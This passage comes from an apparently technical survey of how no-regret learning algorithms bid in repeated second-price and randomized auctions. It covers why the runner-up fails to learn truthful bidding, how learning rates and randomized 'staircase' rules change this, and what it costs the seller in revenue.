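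In their model, the high bidder values the item at v and the runner-up values it at w. Each may bid only from 0 up to its own value, in small steps, and starts out equally likely to choose any of these bids. Both have full feedback. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, as the number of rounds grows, the high bidder becomes equally likely to choose any bid above w, up to and including v. The runner-up still chooses every bid from 0 to w with positive probability, and higher bids are at least as likely as lower ones. In the long run the high bidder always wins and pays an average price strictly below w.

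So neither bidder becomes truthful. With values of 1 and 0.5 and bids in steps of 0.01, the high bidder ends up bidding its true value of 1 in only 2% of rounds, as often as it bids 0.51. These untruthful bids cost neither bidder anything, but the runner-up's bids cost the seller revenue because they set the price.

### Why the runner-up stops learning

The proof starts from the fact that the truthful bid never earns less than any other, so under multiplicative weights the probability of choosing it never falls. With 51 possible bids from 0 to 0.5, the runner-up bids its true value of 0.5 at least once in 51 rounds on average, whatever the high bidder does.

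When the runner-up bids 0.5, the high bidder earns 0.5 by bidding 0.51 and loses with any bid below 0.5. The total earnings from bidding 0.51 therefore pull ahead of those from any bid below 0.5 by at least 0.5/51, or about 0.01, per round on average. With a learning rate of 0.01, the probability of each such bid, relative to that of 0.51, falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) at least once every 10,200 rounds. A bid of exactly 0.5 ties with the runner-up's truthful bid, so its relative probability falls at half that speed or faster. Very low bids fade much sooner, because most of the runner-up's other bids beat them too. The probability that the high bidder bids 0.5 or less shrinks geometrically, so the expected number of rounds in which it does so is finite.

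The runner-up learns only from the limited number of rounds in which the high bidder bids below 0.5. Each of these rounds adds at most 0.5 to the truthful bid's lead over a bid of 0. In all other rounds, all of the runner-up's bids earn zero, so its totals and probabilities stay the same.

Suppose that, by the time the high bidder stops losing, the runner-up's truthful bid of 0.5 has earned 100 more in total than a bid of 0 would have. With a learning rate of 0.01, the runner-up is then exp(0.01 × 100) = e times as likely to bid 0.5 as to bid 0, and further rounds don't change that ratio. Since each of the other 49 bids is at least as likely as 0, the runner-up bids truthfully in at most about 5% of rounds.

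The runner-up's higher bids stay somewhat more likely because whenever a low bid earned a profit in an early round, every higher bid up to 0.5 would have won at the same price. Kolumbus and Nisan describe this as a memory of the early wins.

The runner-up's algorithm meets all the guarantees that theorists require of it. Its total regret is at most about 100, or 0.00002 per round over five million rounds. A lead of 100 is also soon far below the mean-based threshold.

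### Why a smaller learning rate does not help

A smaller learning rate gives the runner-up more time to learn, because the high bidder takes longer to give up its losing bids, but it leaves the ratio unchanged. With a rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the high bidder makes about ten times as many bids below 0.5, and the truthful bid's lead reaches about 1,000 instead of 100. The runner-up also responds to that lead a tenth as strongly, so the ratio is again exp(0.001 × 1,000) = e.

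Aggarwal and colleagues make this step precise. Kolumbus and Nisan treat the number of low bids by the high bidder as a constant. This is true for any given learning rate, but designers usually set a smaller rate for a longer horizon. Aggarwal and colleagues divide the rounds into epochs whose length is proportional to 1/η, and show that the high bidder's probability of making a losing bid falls at least tenfold from one epoch to the next. The expected number of losing bids is then at most 16Δ²/(ηc), where Δ is the number of grid steps between 0 and 1 and c is the high bidder's profit per round under truthful bidding. Each losing bid adds at most 1 to the runner-up's total gain from bidding truthfully rather than lower. Multiplying this gain by the runner-up's learning rate gives a bound that does not depend on η. This requires the two bidders to have similar learning rates, and Aggarwal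 and colleagues point out that Kolumbus and Nisan implicitly assume identical rates in their proof.

These bounds prove little about the size of the effect. With ten grid steps and c = 0.5, Aggarwal and colleagues' argument guarantees only that the bid of 0 has probability at least e^(−323,200)/10, which has more than 140,000 zeros after the decimal point. Their theorem rules out convergence to truthful bidding, but it allows a runner-up to bid truthfully in all but one round in a trillion.

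A rough calculation gives a more useful number. It assumes values of 1 and 0.5, a fine grid, a small learning rate, and runner-up bids that stay close to uniform.

- A bid of x below 0.5 costs the high bidder (0.5 − x)(1.5 − x) per round on average, so it survives for about 1/(η(0.5 − x)(1.5 − x)) rounds.
- Each time the high bidder bids x, the runner-up's truthful bid gains 0.5 − x on a bid of 0.
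- Multiplying the two leaves 1/(η(1.5 − x)). Adding this up over all x below 0.5, and allowing for the high bidder's remaining bids becoming up to twice as likely as they were at the start, gives a total lead between 0.41/η and 0.81/η.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the lead is therefore between about 40 and 80, somewhat less than in the example above. The runner-up ends up between 1.5 and 2.25 times as likely to bid 0.5 as to bid 0, whatever the learning rate, and its average bid is between 0.267 and 0.284. If it had learned nothing and bid uniformly, its average bid would be 0.25.

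A learning rate that falls over time can make matters worse. If the algorithm multiplies each bid's total payoff by the current rate, early wins count for less and less. Suppose the rate is 1/√t and the truthful bid's lead over a bid of 0 has stopped at 100. The truthful bid is then e times as likely as a bid of 0 in round 10,000 but only about 1.1 times as likely in round one million. The runner-up gradually goes back to bidding uniformly at random.

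### Simulated prices

Kolumbus and Nisan simulated five million auctions between bidders with values of 1 and 0.5. After a short opening phase the high bidder won every time and paid about 0.27 on average, inside the range that the rough calculation gives. Truthful bidding would have brought the seller 0.5, so the seller lost nearly half its revenue. They also ran sequences of 50,000 auctions with other no-regret learners:

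| Algorithm | Average price |
|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, linear updates | 0.271 ± 0.003 |
| Multiplicative weights, exponential updates | 0.270 ± 0.005 |
| Follow the perturbed leader | 0.26 ± 0.11 |
| Follow the perturbed leader, with older rounds discounted | 0.256 ± 0.017 |

Follow the perturbed leader adds a random bonus to each bid's total and plays the bid with the highest sum. Its prices vary far more than those of the other algorithms. In the version that Hartline describes, the algorithm draws the bonuses once, before the first round. If Kolumbus and Nisan used a single draw too, a runner-up whose totals had stopped changing would repeat the same bid forever, and the price would differ from run to run, which would explain the wide spread. The discounted version comes closest to 0.25, as one would expect if early wins fade from its totals.

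The same pattern appears in the generalized second-price auction, which search engines have used to sell several ad positions at once. Each advertiser pays the next-highest bid per click. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two bidders, again with values of 1 and 0.5, and two positions, the lower of which got half as many clicks. The two bidders' bid ranges now overlapped a little, around 0.4, but their bids moved together closely enough that the bidder with the higher value almost always got the top position.

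All of these simulations have two bidders, which probably exaggerates the seller's loss. Kolumbus and Nisan expect a smaller loss in practice, where many advertisers compete and their values differ from auction to auction, though they doubt that it is negligible. With fixed values and several losing bidders, the price is the highest losing bid. If nine losers with values of 0.5 each bid uniformly between 0 and 0.5, that price averages 0.45, compared with 0.25 when there is one loser.

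### Which outcomes mean-based learners can settle on

The theorem applies to multiplicative weights, but Kolumbus and Nisan also have a result for all mean-based no-regret learners. It uses a narrower kind of coarse correlated equilibrium, which they call co-undominated. In such an equilibrium, no bid that a bidder uses is weakly dominated when only the bids its rival uses are considered.

They prove that if two mean-based no-regret learners play any finite game and the share of rounds spent on each pair of actions converges, the limit is a co-undominated equilibrium. Suppose one bid is weakly dominated by another against the bids the rival keeps using. Its cumulative payoff then falls behind the better bid's at a steady rate until the gap exceeds the mean-based threshold. After that the learner almost stops using the dominated bid, so it cannot be part of the limit.

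The definition covers two players. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) applies the concept to auctions with reserve prices and notes that its results extend to more than two players.

In a second-price auction, this implies that the high bidder always wins. If one of the high bidder's bids sometimes lost, a bid one step above w would have won those rounds at a profit and done at least as well in every other round, because the runner-up never bids above w. The losing bid would therefore be weakly dominated against the runner-up's actual bids, so it cannot be part of a co-undominated equilibrium.

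This reasoning fails for the runner-up. Once all of the high bidder's bids are above w, every bid the runner-up could make earns zero, so none of them dominates another. With values of 1 and 0.5, bids of 0.8 and 0.1 form a co-undominated equilibrium with a price of 0.1, and bids of 1 and 0.5 form another with a price of 0.5. Co-undominated equilibria can have any price from zero up to the runner-up's value, and which price the seller gets depends only on the learners' early history.

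Even the result about the winner depends on the ban on overbidding. Without the ban, there would be another co-undominated equilibrium, in which the runner-up bids 1.2, the high bidder bids 0, and the runner-up wins for free.

### Giving an agent a false value

The bidding algorithms discussed so far use the bidder's true value, but an advertiser's agent has only the value that its user reports. Because the price depends on what the two agents learn early on, users can gain by reporting a false value.

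Kolumbus and Nisan consider a user whose true value is 0.4 and whose rival has reported 0.5. If the user reports 0.4, its agent becomes the runner-up and always loses in the long run. If the user reports 1, its agent becomes the high bidder and the auctions proceed as in the main simulation. The user then wins every time at an average price of about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per auction. In an ordinary second-price auction, a user who exaggerated this way would pay 0.5 for something worth 0.4.

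They simulated 50,000 auctions for each of a range of reports. A report only slightly above 0.5 did not benefit the user, because the user's agent takes a long time to learn to stay above the rival, and the rival earns enough early profits to learn to bid high. The further the report rises above 0.5, the less often the agent bids below 0.5 in the opening phase and the closer the rival's bids stay to uniform. By the rough calculation above, a report of 2 would bring the average price down to about 0.254, so even a user whose true value is 1 would gain about 0.02 per auction by reporting 2.

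This can happen even though the agent has low regret, meaning it does nearly as well as any fixed bid could have done against the rival's actual bids, because the user's report also affects those bids. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) presents a general model of such situations, called a meta-game. Each user reports parameters to an agent, the agents play a game repeatedly, and each user's payoff is the average result measured by the user's true parameters. The meta-game is "manipulation-free" if truthful reporting by everyone is a Nash equilibrium.

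Players gain from misreporting in many games besides auctions. In one of the paper's examples, two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit. If both report it, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one firm instead reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent responds by producing less, and the misreporting firm's profit rises to 1/32. But when both firms misreport optimally, they both report 2/5 and each earns only 1/50. Their customers benefit because the price drops from 2/3 to 3/5.

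In the second-price auction, the seller may be the one who loses. Suppose one user has a true value of 0.4, the other has 0.5, and the platform accepts reports up to 2. Whichever user intends to win should report 2, since a higher report always lowers the price. The price will then be about half of the other user's report, so winning is profitable as long as that report is less than roughly twice the winner's true value. The losing user earns nothing with any report below 2. If it also reported 2, it could win, but it would pay far more than the item is worth to it.

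The meta-game therefore has two families of equilibria. In one, the user with value 0.5 reports 2 and the user with value 0.4 reports anything below about 1. In the other, the user with value 0.4 reports 2 and the user with value 0.5 reports anything below about 0.8, possibly its true value, so the user who values the item less wins every auction. The seller then earns about 0.25 per auction if the loser reports 0.5 and about 0.05 if the loser reports 0.1, compared with 0.4 if both users bid truthfully without agents.

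The users' incentives do not determine which of these equilibria arises, and Kolumbus and Nisan decline to predict the seller's revenue. They point out that the loser's truthful report is a best reply only because it loses, and that it is not a dominant strategy when the other user's value is unknown. In first-price auctions, by contrast, they find that users gain no lasting advantage by misreporting to their own agents.

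Similar problems arise with other kinds of agent. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) studies agents that try to win as much value as possible within a budget. It gives an example of second-price auctions where two advertisers have budgets of 20 and 40, and one of them prefers to misreport its budget. Here too, the report has indirect effects, because each agent's bids change what the other agents have to pay.

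*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that the second-price auction is unstable when regret-minimizing agents can pay one another, and that the seller's revenue may fall to zero. The high bidder has an incentive to pay its rivals to bid zero, and a runner-up that always loses is cheap to persuade. Suppose bidding truthfully has earned the runner-up 100 more in total than bidding 0 would have, and the high bidder starts paying it 0.001 for every bid of 0. After 100,000 auctions, the payments cancel that lead. With a learning rate of 0.01, the runner-up bids 0 more than 99% of the time after a million auctions, and the high bidder pays 0.001 per auction to save about 0.27.

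### How this fits with the theorem on redrawn values

Feng and colleagues proved that mean-based learners do become truthful in the same auction. The two theorems are consistent because they make different assumptions:

| | Feng and colleagues | Kolumbus and Nisan |
|---|---|---|
| Values | A new draw every round | The same in every round |
| Highest rival value | Every level has probability at least τ | Always the same level |
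| Opening rounds | Long phase of random bidding by everyone | No separate phase |
| Learners | Any mean-based algorithm | Multiplicative weights |
| Bids above one's value | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Number of bidders | Any | Two |

Neither the choice of learner nor the number of bidders explains the difference. Feng and colleagues' theorem covers Kolumbus and Nisan's fixed-rate multiplicative weights, which is mean-based, and it includes the case of two bidders.

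The ban on overbidding probably matters little when the learning rate is small. A runner-up with a value of 0.5 who sometimes bid 0.8 would learn to stop, because the high bidder's bids are spread over the whole range from 0.51 to 1 and the runner-up would keep winning some auctions at a loss. Underbidding, by contrast, costs the runner-up nothing once the high bidder always wins. Aggarwal and colleagues remark that their proof would still work with overbidding, though with different constants.

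The most important assumption is whether values are fixed or redrawn each round. With fixed values, the highest rival value is always the same and has probability 0 at every other level, so no positive τ exists and Feng and colleagues' theorem does not apply. When values are redrawn, the runner-up in one round may be the high bidder in the next, so false bids keep losing money. In the earlier example with two bidders and ten equally likely values, the least costly mistakes lose 0.005 per round. With a learning rate of 0.01, the probability of such a mistake falls by a factor of e every 20,000 rounds for as long as the auctions continue.

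Exploration also affects how close bids get to true values, even when those values are fixed. Suppose the runner-up has a value of 0.5 and both bidders begin with T₀ rounds of bids drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In these rounds, a bid b below 0.5 earns an average of (0.5 − b)²/2 less per round than a truthful bid. Once exploration ends, the runner-up's bids are distributed like the lower half of a bell curve centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(ηT₀), where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01, 10,000 rounds of exploration give a standard deviation of 0.1 and an average price of about 0.42, while a million rounds give an average price of about 0.49.

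Kolumbus and Nisan are therefore right that a long enough exploration phase would largely remove the problem they found. But the phase must be long compared with 1/η, and designers usually make η smaller when the horizon is longer. With η = 1/√T and five million auctions, reaching a price of 0.42 would take about 224,000 rounds of exploration. The opening phase of multiplicative weights acts as a short exploration phase, since the bidders start out bidding almost at random. But the high bidder ends it after a time proportional to 1/η, when the evidence for truthful bidding is only just beginning to affect the runner-up's bids.

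The benefit of exploration also doesn't last if the learner multiplies its payoff totals by a falling rate, because its bids slowly return to a uniform distribution. Aggarwal and colleagues restore truthful bidding without either assumption by having the seller randomize who gets the item, so that the runner-up keeps learning.

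## How learning speed and randomized rules change the result

In Kolumbus and Nisan's theorem, both bidders learn at the same speed, and the runner-up never learns to bid its true value. Aggarwal and colleagues let the speeds differ and prove that the runner-up learns to bid its true value if it learns fast enough relative to the winner. Because sellers rarely control how fast bidders learn, they also identify auction rules under which bidders learn to bid truthfully at any speed. These rules add a little randomness to who gets the item.

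### When the runner-up learns faster

The result on speed covers every deterministic truthful auction of a single item, meaning one that uses no randomness and in which no bid does better than bidding one's true value. In all of these auctions, raising a bid never turns a win into a loss, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Examples include a second-price auction with a reserve price and an auction in which the seller adds 0.3 to one favored bidder's bid before comparing the two. Because the favored bidder can win with the lower value, Aggarwal and colleagues state their result in terms of whoever would win if both bid truthfully. In a plain second-price auction, that is the bidder with the higher value.

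There are two bidders with fixed values. Both use multiplicative weights with full feedback and never bid above their values. Their learning rates shrink as the number of auctions T grows, though more slowly than 1/T and faster than 1/log T. The outcome depends on the runner-up's rate divided by the winner's:

- If this ratio grows without limit as T grows, the runner-up's bid settles on its true value.
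- If the ratio stays bounded, the runner-up keeps some probability on every bid down to zero, and its average bid stays below its true value.

In both cases the winner ends up bidding somewhere between the price and its own value.

The first result also requires that there be cases where the runner-up could win by bidding its true value but would lose with a slightly lower bid. If the reserve price is 0.6 and the runner-up values the item at 0.5, none of its permitted bids can win, so no learning speed can teach it to bid its true value.

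The winner's learning rate η_W determines how long it keeps making losing bids, and so how long the runner-up can learn. As before, the proof divides time into epochs of roughly 1/η_W rounds. One bid can fall behind another by at most 1 per round, so after the first 1/η_W rounds a losing bid is still at least 37% (1/e) as likely as the winner's best bid. The winner therefore keeps making losing bids throughout the first epoch, and the runner-up's truthful bid builds a lead proportional to 1/η_W. In later epochs the winner's losing bids become geometrically less likely, which caps the total lead at a larger multiple of 1/η_W. Multiplicative weights scales this lead by the runner-up's own learning rate, η_R, so how strongly the runner-up comes to prefer its true value depends on η_R/η_W.

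Suppose T = 1 million. The runner-up has value 0.5 and learns at rate T^(−1/3) = 0.01, and the high bidder has value 1 and learns at rate η_W = T^(−1/2) = 0.001. For a rough estimate, suppose also that the high bidder faces a bid of 0.5 in every round. Each winning bid then earns it 0.5, so after t rounds it still bids below 0.5 with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5·η_W·t)). Summed over all rounds, this gives about 1.39/η_W = 1,390 losing bids. These are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so each adds 0.25 on average to the lead of the runner-up's truthful bid over a bid of 0, for a final lead of about 347. At a rate of 0.01, the runner-up is then exp(3.47) ≈ 32 times as likely to bid 0.5 as to bid 0.

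Its average bid, however, is only about 0.35. The low bids have mostly gone, but bids just below 0.5 cost so little that the runner-up has hardly begun to drop them. The ratio of the two rates is T^(1/6), which grows very slowly:

| Runner-up's rate divided by high bidder's | Auctions at which T^(−1/3) and T^(−1/2) give this ratio | Runner-up's average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 million, with the rates swapped | 0.25 |
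| 1 | none beyond the first | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1 million | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1 trillion | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 10^18 | 0.485 |

The shortcut gives 0.264 for equal learning rates, slightly below the 0.27 that Kolumbus and Nisan found in simulations, so the other averages are probably a little low too. A trillion auctions would take about 32 years at a thousand auctions a second.

Aggarwal and colleagues call the threshold a sharp phase transition, which is true in the limit, but at any given number of auctions the change is gradual. The theorem puts a runner-up who always learns exactly ten times as fast as its rival on the failing side, and one who uses a learning rate of T^(−1/3) against T^(−1/2) on the succeeding side. In a run of one million auctions, however, both learn ten times as fast as their rivals. The proof also guarantees very little at this scale. With bids in steps of 0.1 and ties going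 to the high bidder, the first epoch ensures, with high probability, only about 17 rounds in which the high bidder bids 0.4. In each of these rounds, the runner-up would earn 0.1 more by bidding 0.5 than by bidding 0.4. Together, they make the runner-up about 2% more likely to bid 0.5 than 0.4.

### Who would choose to learn fast?

A designer who cares about regret has no obvious reason to pick the faster rate. Hartline explains that a high rate adjusts quickly but is more sensitive to noise that an adversary controls, and that the standard compromise is a rate of order 1/√T. At a rate of T^(−1/3), the guaranteed average regret also shrinks only like T^(−1/3). The runner-up's owner gains nothing lasting from the extra speed either, because a truthful runner-up still loses every auction. The high bidder does benefit from learning faster, since swapping the two rates in the example above cuts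 the price it pays from about 0.35 to about 0.25. Incentives can also favor slow learning. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) prove that firms in a pricing game choose sluggish algorithms in equilibrium, because a fast one speeds up the rival's competitive response.

Suppose two advertisers choose their algorithms and then draw their values independently from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the higher value. If one learns much faster than the other, the faster learner is the runner-up only half the time, and the rest of the time the price stays too low. If they learn at similar speeds, the runner-up's bid stays below its value whichever advertiser it is. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that truthful bidding fails with probability at least one half.

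That figure is slightly lower when the two values can be equal, because a truthful winner then earns nothing and the theorem does not apply. With eleven equally likely values from 0 to 1, the two values are equal one time in eleven, so the argument guarantees failure in 5 cases out of 11, about 45%. The difference is negligible on a fine grid.

### Auctions in which every false bid costs something

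In a deterministic auction, against any given set of rival bids, all of a bidder's winning bids earn the same payoff, and so do all its losing bids. A learner can't tell bids with the same outcome apart. In a strictly incentive-compatible auction, the truthful bid earns strictly more than every other bid, whatever the rivals bid. This requires the chance of winning to rise whenever the bid rises, so the seller has to randomize.

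Aggarwal and colleagues' example, which they call the staircase auction, works as follows for two bidders. The seller picks one of them by a fair coin toss and gives that bidder the item with probability equal to its bid b, so each bidder wins with probability b/2. A general formula, due to the economist Roger Myerson, gives the payment that makes truthful bidding optimal: the bid times the chance of winning, minus the area under the winning-chance curve up to the bid. Here that is b·b/2 − b²/4 = b²/4. A bidder with value v who bids b therefore expects to earn

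v·b/2 − b²/4,

which is largest at b = v, where it equals v²/4. The truthful bid leads any other bid by v²/4 − v·b/2 + b²/4 = (v − b)²/4.

The seller can get the same result in a more familiar way. It draws a secret price between 0 and 1, offers the item to the chosen bidder, and sells at the secret price if the bid is at least that high. As in a second-price auction, a false bid earns less than a truthful one when the price falls between the bid and the true value. The secret price keeps falling in that gap, even in cases where a rival's bids would stop doing so. Neither bidder's payoff depends on the other's bid, so a high bidder who has learned to win can't stop the runner-up from getting evidence about which bids earn more.

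Every mean-based learner becomes truthful in a strictly incentive-compatible auction with any number of bidders. Let g be the smallest amount by which the truthful bid's payoff exceeds a false bid's in a round. In the staircase auction with bids in steps of 0.1, g is 0.1²/4 = 0.0025. After t rounds, the truthful bid's total payoff is at least g·t higher than any other bid's, whatever the rivals have done. This lead therefore passes the mean-based threshold γT after γT/g rounds at the latest. Since γ goes to zero as T grows and g does not, the share of rounds the learner needs to become truthful also goes to zero.

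Learning speed affects only how long bidders take to become truthful. If a bidder with value 0.5 uses multiplicative weights at a rate of 0.001, its probability of bidding 0.4, relative to bidding 0.5, falls by a factor of e every 400,000 rounds. After a million rounds, it bids truthfully about 92% of the time. At a rate of 0.01, it would reach that level in a tenth of the time, and its rival's rate would make no difference. The proof also works without the ban on bidding above one's value, because a bidder loses as much by overbidding by 0.1 as by underbidding by 0.1.

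The staircase auction is a poor way to sell things. When bidders with values of 1 and 0.5 bid truthfully, they pay 1/4 and 1/16 on average, so the seller gets 0.3125 per auction, compared with 0.5 in a second-price auction. The bidder with the lower value gets the item a quarter of the time, and nobody gets it another quarter of the time.

### Mixing a little randomness into a second-price auction

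The seller doesn't need to use the staircase rule every time. It can run a staircase auction with probability q and a second-price auction otherwise, without telling bidders which one they are in before they bid. A false bid never does better than a truthful one in the second-price auction and always does worse in the staircase auction, so the mixture is strictly incentive-compatible for any q above zero. A bidder with value v earns at least q(v − b)²/4 more per round by bidding v than by bidding b. When two truthful bidders have values of 1 and 0.5, the seller earns 0.5 − 0.1875q on average.

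| Share of staircase auctions, q | Revenue if both bid truthfully | Rounds for the runner-up's bid of 0.4 to become e times less likely than 0.5, at rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | never, once the high bidder always wins |
| 1% | 0.498 | 40 million |
| 10% | 0.481 | 4 million |
| 100% | 0.3125 | 400,000 |

Aggarwal and colleagues generalize this to any truthful auction and any mean-based no-regret learners. They mix in a strictly incentive-compatible auction with a share q = 2γ/g, using the slowest bidder's γ. This share is just large enough for everyone to become truthful before the auctions run out. As T grows, q shrinks to zero, so the mixture gets arbitrarily close to the original auction while the bidders still learn to bid truthfully.

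The recipe applies only when there are many auctions, because q can't exceed 1. For multiplicative weights with a rate of 1/√T, it needs about 29 million auctions if bids are in steps of 0.1, and about 800 billion if they are in steps of 0.01. These numbers are so large because the guarantee requires the learner to distinguish neighboring bids, even though on a fine grid the seller would lose little if the learner confused them.

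Mixing also removes most of the gain from giving an agent a false value. In the earlier example, the user with a true value of 0.4 profited from reporting 1 because the rival's agent underbid. In the mixture, the rival's agent learns to bid its reported value of 0.5 whatever the user reports, so a user who reports 1 would win most auctions at a loss of 0.1 each. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, for any truthful auction, a suitable mixture limits each user's gain from misreporting to a vanishing amount per auction.

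### What learning bidders cost the seller

Myerson proved in 1981 that when bidders are fully rational and draw their values from the same well-behaved distribution, a second-price auction with the right reserve price earns the seller as much as any auction can. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that this no longer holds when bidders are learning. If two bidders draw their values from a uniform distribution and keep them, a second-price auction with practically any reserve earns less than it would from truthful bidders, by an amount that does not shrink as T grows. Their theorem is stated for mean-based learners in general, but the proof relies on the result for multiplicative weights. A randomized mixture based on Myerson's auction comes within a vanishing amount of his optimal revenue, so it earns strictly more than any reserve price can.

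In a simple case that shows the rough amounts, values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the runner-up has learned nothing and bids uniformly between 0 and its value. This slightly exaggerates the problem.

| Reserve price | Revenue with truthful bidders | Revenue with a runner-up who has learned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.382 |
| 0.567 | 0.412 | 0.388 |

A reserve of 0.5 is best against truthful bidders. It still recovers most of the revenue when the runner-up doesn't learn, because the reserve often sets the price instead of the runner-up's bid. The best reserve is then higher, at about 0.567, because the seller loses less by excluding a runner-up who bids low anyway. Even with that reserve, the seller earns about 7% less than truthful bidders would pay.

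Aggarwal and colleagues ask how much revenue a seller who knows nothing about the bidders' values loses over T auctions, compared with a second-price auction with truthful bids. If the seller has to keep one rule throughout, the loss is of order T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The runner-up learns only from the share q of auctions that are randomized, so with a learning rate of 1/√T it needs a number of rounds proportional to √T/q, and the seller loses a constant amount in each. After that, the seller loses an amount proportional to q per round because of the randomization, or qT in total. The sum of √T/q and qT is smallest when q is T^(−1/4), which makes both terms T^(3/4). No truthful rule that stays the same throughout can do better, even if the high bidder bids truthfully from the first round.

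A seller who can change the rule once does much better by running the staircase auction long enough for the bidders to become truthful, then switching to a second-price auction. The loss falls to order √T, again apart from logarithmic factors. The runner-up stops learning after the switch. In a plain second-price auction this keeps its bids low, but here it has already learned to bid its true value, and the truthful bid's lead can't shrink afterward. The seller has to fix the time of the switch in advance, because bidders might gain by bidding falsely if their bids affected the timing.

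No schedule can do better than √T, even if the seller knows both values and uses a different truthful auction in every round. Whatever auctions the seller uses, multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1/√T stays close to its starting point for roughly the first √T rounds.

The constants behind these orders are large. With bids in steps of 1/Δ, the loss under the two-stage schedule grows like Δ²√T. For steps of 0.01, that is 10,000·√T, which is less than T only after 100 million auctions. (The paper gives the length of the first stage as √T/Δ², but its proof implies Δ²√T.) A better-designed first-stage auction can't reduce the factor Δ². A bidder's chance of winning can rise by at most 1 over Δ steps, so at some step it rises by at most 1/Δ. At that step, the truthful bid's advantage over the next lower bid is at most 1/Δ². The staircase auction spreads the rise evenly, which is the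 best a seller can do without knowing where the values lie.

For a seller with a million auctions and bidders with values of 1 and 0.5, these guarantees say nothing useful, but randomness still helps. If both bidders use a rate of 0.001 on a fine grid, the average revenue per auction is roughly:

| Rule | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| Second-price auction throughout | 0.27 |
| Staircase auction in a constant 30% of rounds | 0.35 |
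| Staircase auction for 200,000 rounds, then second-price | 0.38 |
| Second-price auction with truthful bidders | 0.50 |

These estimates treat learning as smooth and ignore random variation between runs. The two-stage schedule recovers about half of what the seller loses to learning bidders, although the runner-up still bids only 0.42 on average after the switch. The best constant share is about 30%, and revenue changes little between 20% and 40%.

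### More bidders, other learners and less feedback

The learning-rate threshold covers two bidders who use multiplicative weights and see what every bid would have earned. The results on strictly incentive-compatible auctions are broader. In one such auction with n bidders, the seller picks a bidder at random and sells to that bidder with probability equal to its bid. The truthful bid's lead over a bid of b is (v − b)²/(2n), so learning takes longer in proportion to n. At a learning rate of 0.001 with ten bidders, it takes two million rounds for the runner-up's bid of 0.4 to become e times less likely, up from 400,000 with two bidders.

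Nisan and Zerah's theorem on domination-avoiding learners extends the result to more algorithms. It holds for any number of players. In a strictly incentive-compatible auction, it rules out every false bid, because each one is strictly dominated. The theorem covers multiplicative weights with a falling learning rate, which is not mean-based, and algorithms that minimize internal regret, which can't be mean-based. (An algorithm has low internal regret if it would have gained little by replacing any one bid with another every time it made that bid.) It also covers learners that run a separate copy of an algorithm for each of finitely many situations. Its conclusion is weaker than Aggarwal and colleagues' because it concerns the share of rounds with false bids, not the bids in any particular late round.

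Nisan and Zerah's definition also requires the truthful bid to earn the most in nearly every round. That holds in the staircase auction if learners see what each bid would earn on average over the seller's coin tosses, as Aggarwal and colleagues assume. A learner who sees only the actual results sees the truthful bid and a nearby false bid earn the same in most rounds, because the secret price seldom falls between them. Mean-based learners can handle these ties because the false bid's rare losses still add up in their totals.

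Aggarwal and colleagues only briefly sketch the case of payoff-only feedback. Their positive results apply to any mean-based learner, including EXP3, the version of multiplicative weights for this kind of feedback, but the seller loses more. They mention a rate of order T^(1/4) for EXP3, presumably meaning that γ shrinks like T^(−1/4). Their formulas would then put the seller's loss at order T^(3/4) if the seller changes the rule once and T^(7/8) if the rule stays fixed.

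The threshold could look different with payoff-only feedback, because such learners have to keep experimenting. If the high bidder picks a random bid in 1% of rounds, half of those bids are below 0.5, and each gives the runner-up new evidence that bidding 0.5 is better than bidding 0. At a learning rate of 0.001, a million rounds of this evidence alone would make the runner-up about 3.5 times as likely to bid 0.5 as to bid 0. The effect lasts only as long as the high bidder keeps experimenting, and algorithms usually experiment less when the horizon is longer.

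The ban on bidding above one's value also protects the bidders from the seller. Aggarwal and colleagues note that without it, a seller free to use untruthful auctions can extract the items' entire value from mean-based learners whose values change every round. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for bidding algorithms that limit the seller's revenue to Myerson's optimum, with any number of learning bidders and a seller who may change the auction format from round to round.

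## Bidders who must win to learn what an item is worth

The learners discussed so far knew their own values and only had to find the best bid. An advertiser often doesn't know what a click is worth, because that depends on how many of the people who click go on to buy something. The advertiser can find this out only by winning the ad space.

Suppose the item's worth varies from auction to auction around a fixed average v, independently of everyone's bids. A bidder who wins at price m then gains v − m on average, so the usual argument for truthful bidding still holds, with truthful bidding now meaning a bid of v instead of a known value.

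Bidding an item's average value can lose money if the value and the highest rival bid are not independent. Suppose that half the time the item is worth 1 and the highest rival bid is 0.8, and otherwise the item is worth nothing and the highest rival bid is 0.1. The item's average value is 0.5, but a bid of 0.5 wins only when the item is worthless and loses 0.05 per auction on average. A bid of 0.9 wins every auction and earns 0.05 on average.

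### The bidder who stops too soon

An obvious method is to win once and then always bid the average of the values seen so far. Suppose the item is worth 1 or 0 with equal chance and the highest rival bid is always 0.3. The true average is 0.5, so a truthful bidder earns 0.2 per auction on average.

Half the time, the first item is worthless. The bidder's average is then 0, so it bids 0 and loses the next auction. Because it sees a new value only when it wins, its average stays at 0 and it never wins again. The bidder can also stop winning later. If the first item is worth 1 and the next three are worth nothing, the average falls to 0.25, which is also too low to win. Overall, the bidder has about a 60% chance of stopping at some point. Over 10,000 auctions, its expected regret is about 1,200, out of the 2,000 that a truthful bidder would earn.

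A bidder that bids 0 loses 0.2 per auction on average, but it can't tell, because it doesn't know what the items it lost were worth. If its average is too high instead, it keeps winning and seeing new values, which correct the mistake.

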